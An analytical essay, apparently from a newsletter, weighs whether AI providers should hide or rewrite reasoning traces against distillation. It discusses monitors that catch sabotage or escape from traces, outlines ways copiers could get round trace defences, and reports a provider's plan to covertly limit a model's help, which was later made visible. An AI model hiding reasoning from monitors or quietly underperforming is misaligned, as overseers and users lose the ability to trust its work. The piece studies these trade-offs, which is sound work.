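The newsletter's author expects OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors can still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the trace and the actions. A customer who gets an unaltered trace should therefore compare it with the agent's log of actions. Rewriting the trace still makes it less reliable, because it adds another source of error.

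### Who should see hidden reasoning

Developers and providers disagree about withholding reasoning. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what happened in complex autonomous tasks. If a request uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 of answer (invented figures), a customer who sees only the answer sees about 6% of the text. He accepts that reasoning traces aren't always reliable, but argues that they often give the first sign of an agent going wrong. Without them, he argues, a bad process runs for longer, perhaps until it does something destructive. He gives no figures for how often this happens. Protecting hidden reasoning also makes work for honest developers. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that several have had to adapt their software to Anthropic's restrictions.

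Providers reply that exposed reasoning can transfer dangerous abilities to models without safeguards. OpenAI points out that even harmless outputs may do this, because a student model trained on ordinary programming and defensive security work may learn skills that also help an attacker. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, extracted cyber abilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

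That assessment describes what GLM-5.3 can do, but doesn't show where the ability came from or whether traces contributed more than answers did. OpenAI's own study addresses this more directly, but OKDIARIO reports that the exact traces kept their advantage after further training only at the largest amount of computing tested.

The safety argument for hiding reasoning traces is strong in cybersecurity and biology but weak for routine tasks such as ordering flour. On its own, it would support hiding traces only in some subjects. That line would be hard to draw in programming, where many developers need to diagnose failures and where OpenAI says harmless work can teach offensive skills. Providers also have a commercial reason to hide all traces, since a rival can profit even from harmless ones.

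A provider could check the hidden trace for the customer. The customer would supply a rule, such as "never split an order to avoid approval", and a monitor would return a yes or no on whether the trace showed a violation. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a copier would need an enormous number of requests to reconstruct a trace. This would work for monitoring an agent but much less well for finding faults, because developers often don't know in advance what to ask.

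### Full traces for verified customers

A provider could instead confirm who its customers are and show full traces only to the ones it trusts. Copiers would then try to pass the check, and the campaigns Anthropic alleged in February already relied on fraudulent accounts. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups as common weak points in verification. Many of these customers have good reasons to read traces, so excluding them would defeat much of the purpose of keeping traces available.

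Genuine customers can also pass traces on. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Verifying customers' identities doesn't control where their logs go afterwards. One verified company running 1,000 agent tasks a day would collect 17,000 traces in 17 days, about as many as the smaller of Ding and colleagues' two training collections. A contract might deter the company from selling them. A hidden mark in each customer's traces might identify the seller, but only after the copier had the data.

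### Lower strength for trusted accounts

CALA's adjustable strength would let a provider apply a weaker defence to trusted accounts, but on GSM8K the intermediate settings either give little protection or make the traces visibly worse. The weakest setting tested leaves the traces as fluent as undefended ones but removes only about 10% of the gain from distillation. The third removes about 70% but lowers fluency by 10 points.

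A copier may not need many trusted accounts if CALA behaves like the defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, which did little harm to a student model when it covered only half of the training data. A copier could also send the same questions through a trusted account and an ordinary one, then train a small model on the paired traces to turn defended traces back into clean ones. It would need the trusted account only to collect the training examples. PART's small rewriter learned its edits from similar pairs, and learning to reverse those edits might be no harder where the text still contains all the steps.

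The provider also needs a rule for whom to trust, and any simple rule can be abused. For example, KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's stricter treatment of edited conversations applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. Established customers therefore don't have to rewrite their software, but the rule also exempts anyone who opened accounts before then to copy the model.

### Telling users that a trace has been altered

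A notice that the text has been edited can keep developers from treating it as a record of what the model did, although it can't restore lost steps. To be useful, the notice has to specify the kind of change. For example, "We have moved conclusions ahead of their reasoning" is much more informative than "We may have processed this text".

Anthropic has already had to decide whether to tell users about a comparable intervention. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop the most capable language models, without notifying the user. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog and reported the next day that, after an outcry, Anthropic had agreed to make the limits visible.

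The case concerned help with building models rather than edited traces, but the same considerations apply. In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that choosing the invisible safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff". For suspected distillation, it had chosen to tell users from the start. Fable 5 passes such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and informs the user, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

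Telling users that reasoning traces have been edited helps copiers more when only some traces are labelled. If a provider edits and labels only the traces for suspicious requests, a copier can discard the labelled ones and stop using the accounts that receive them. If the provider edits every trace in the same way and says so once in its documentation, the copier learns little that it couldn't find out alone. For example, PART reduces words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%, and Ding and colleagues found that counting such words could detect 88% of cases with a 1% false-positive rate.

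A provider that defends only some accounts must either leave honest users unsure whether the reasoning they see has been altered or disclose which accounts are exempt, which tells a copier which ones to use. Treating all accounts the same is therefore the easiest policy to disclose, but it doesn't let the provider exempt trusted customers.
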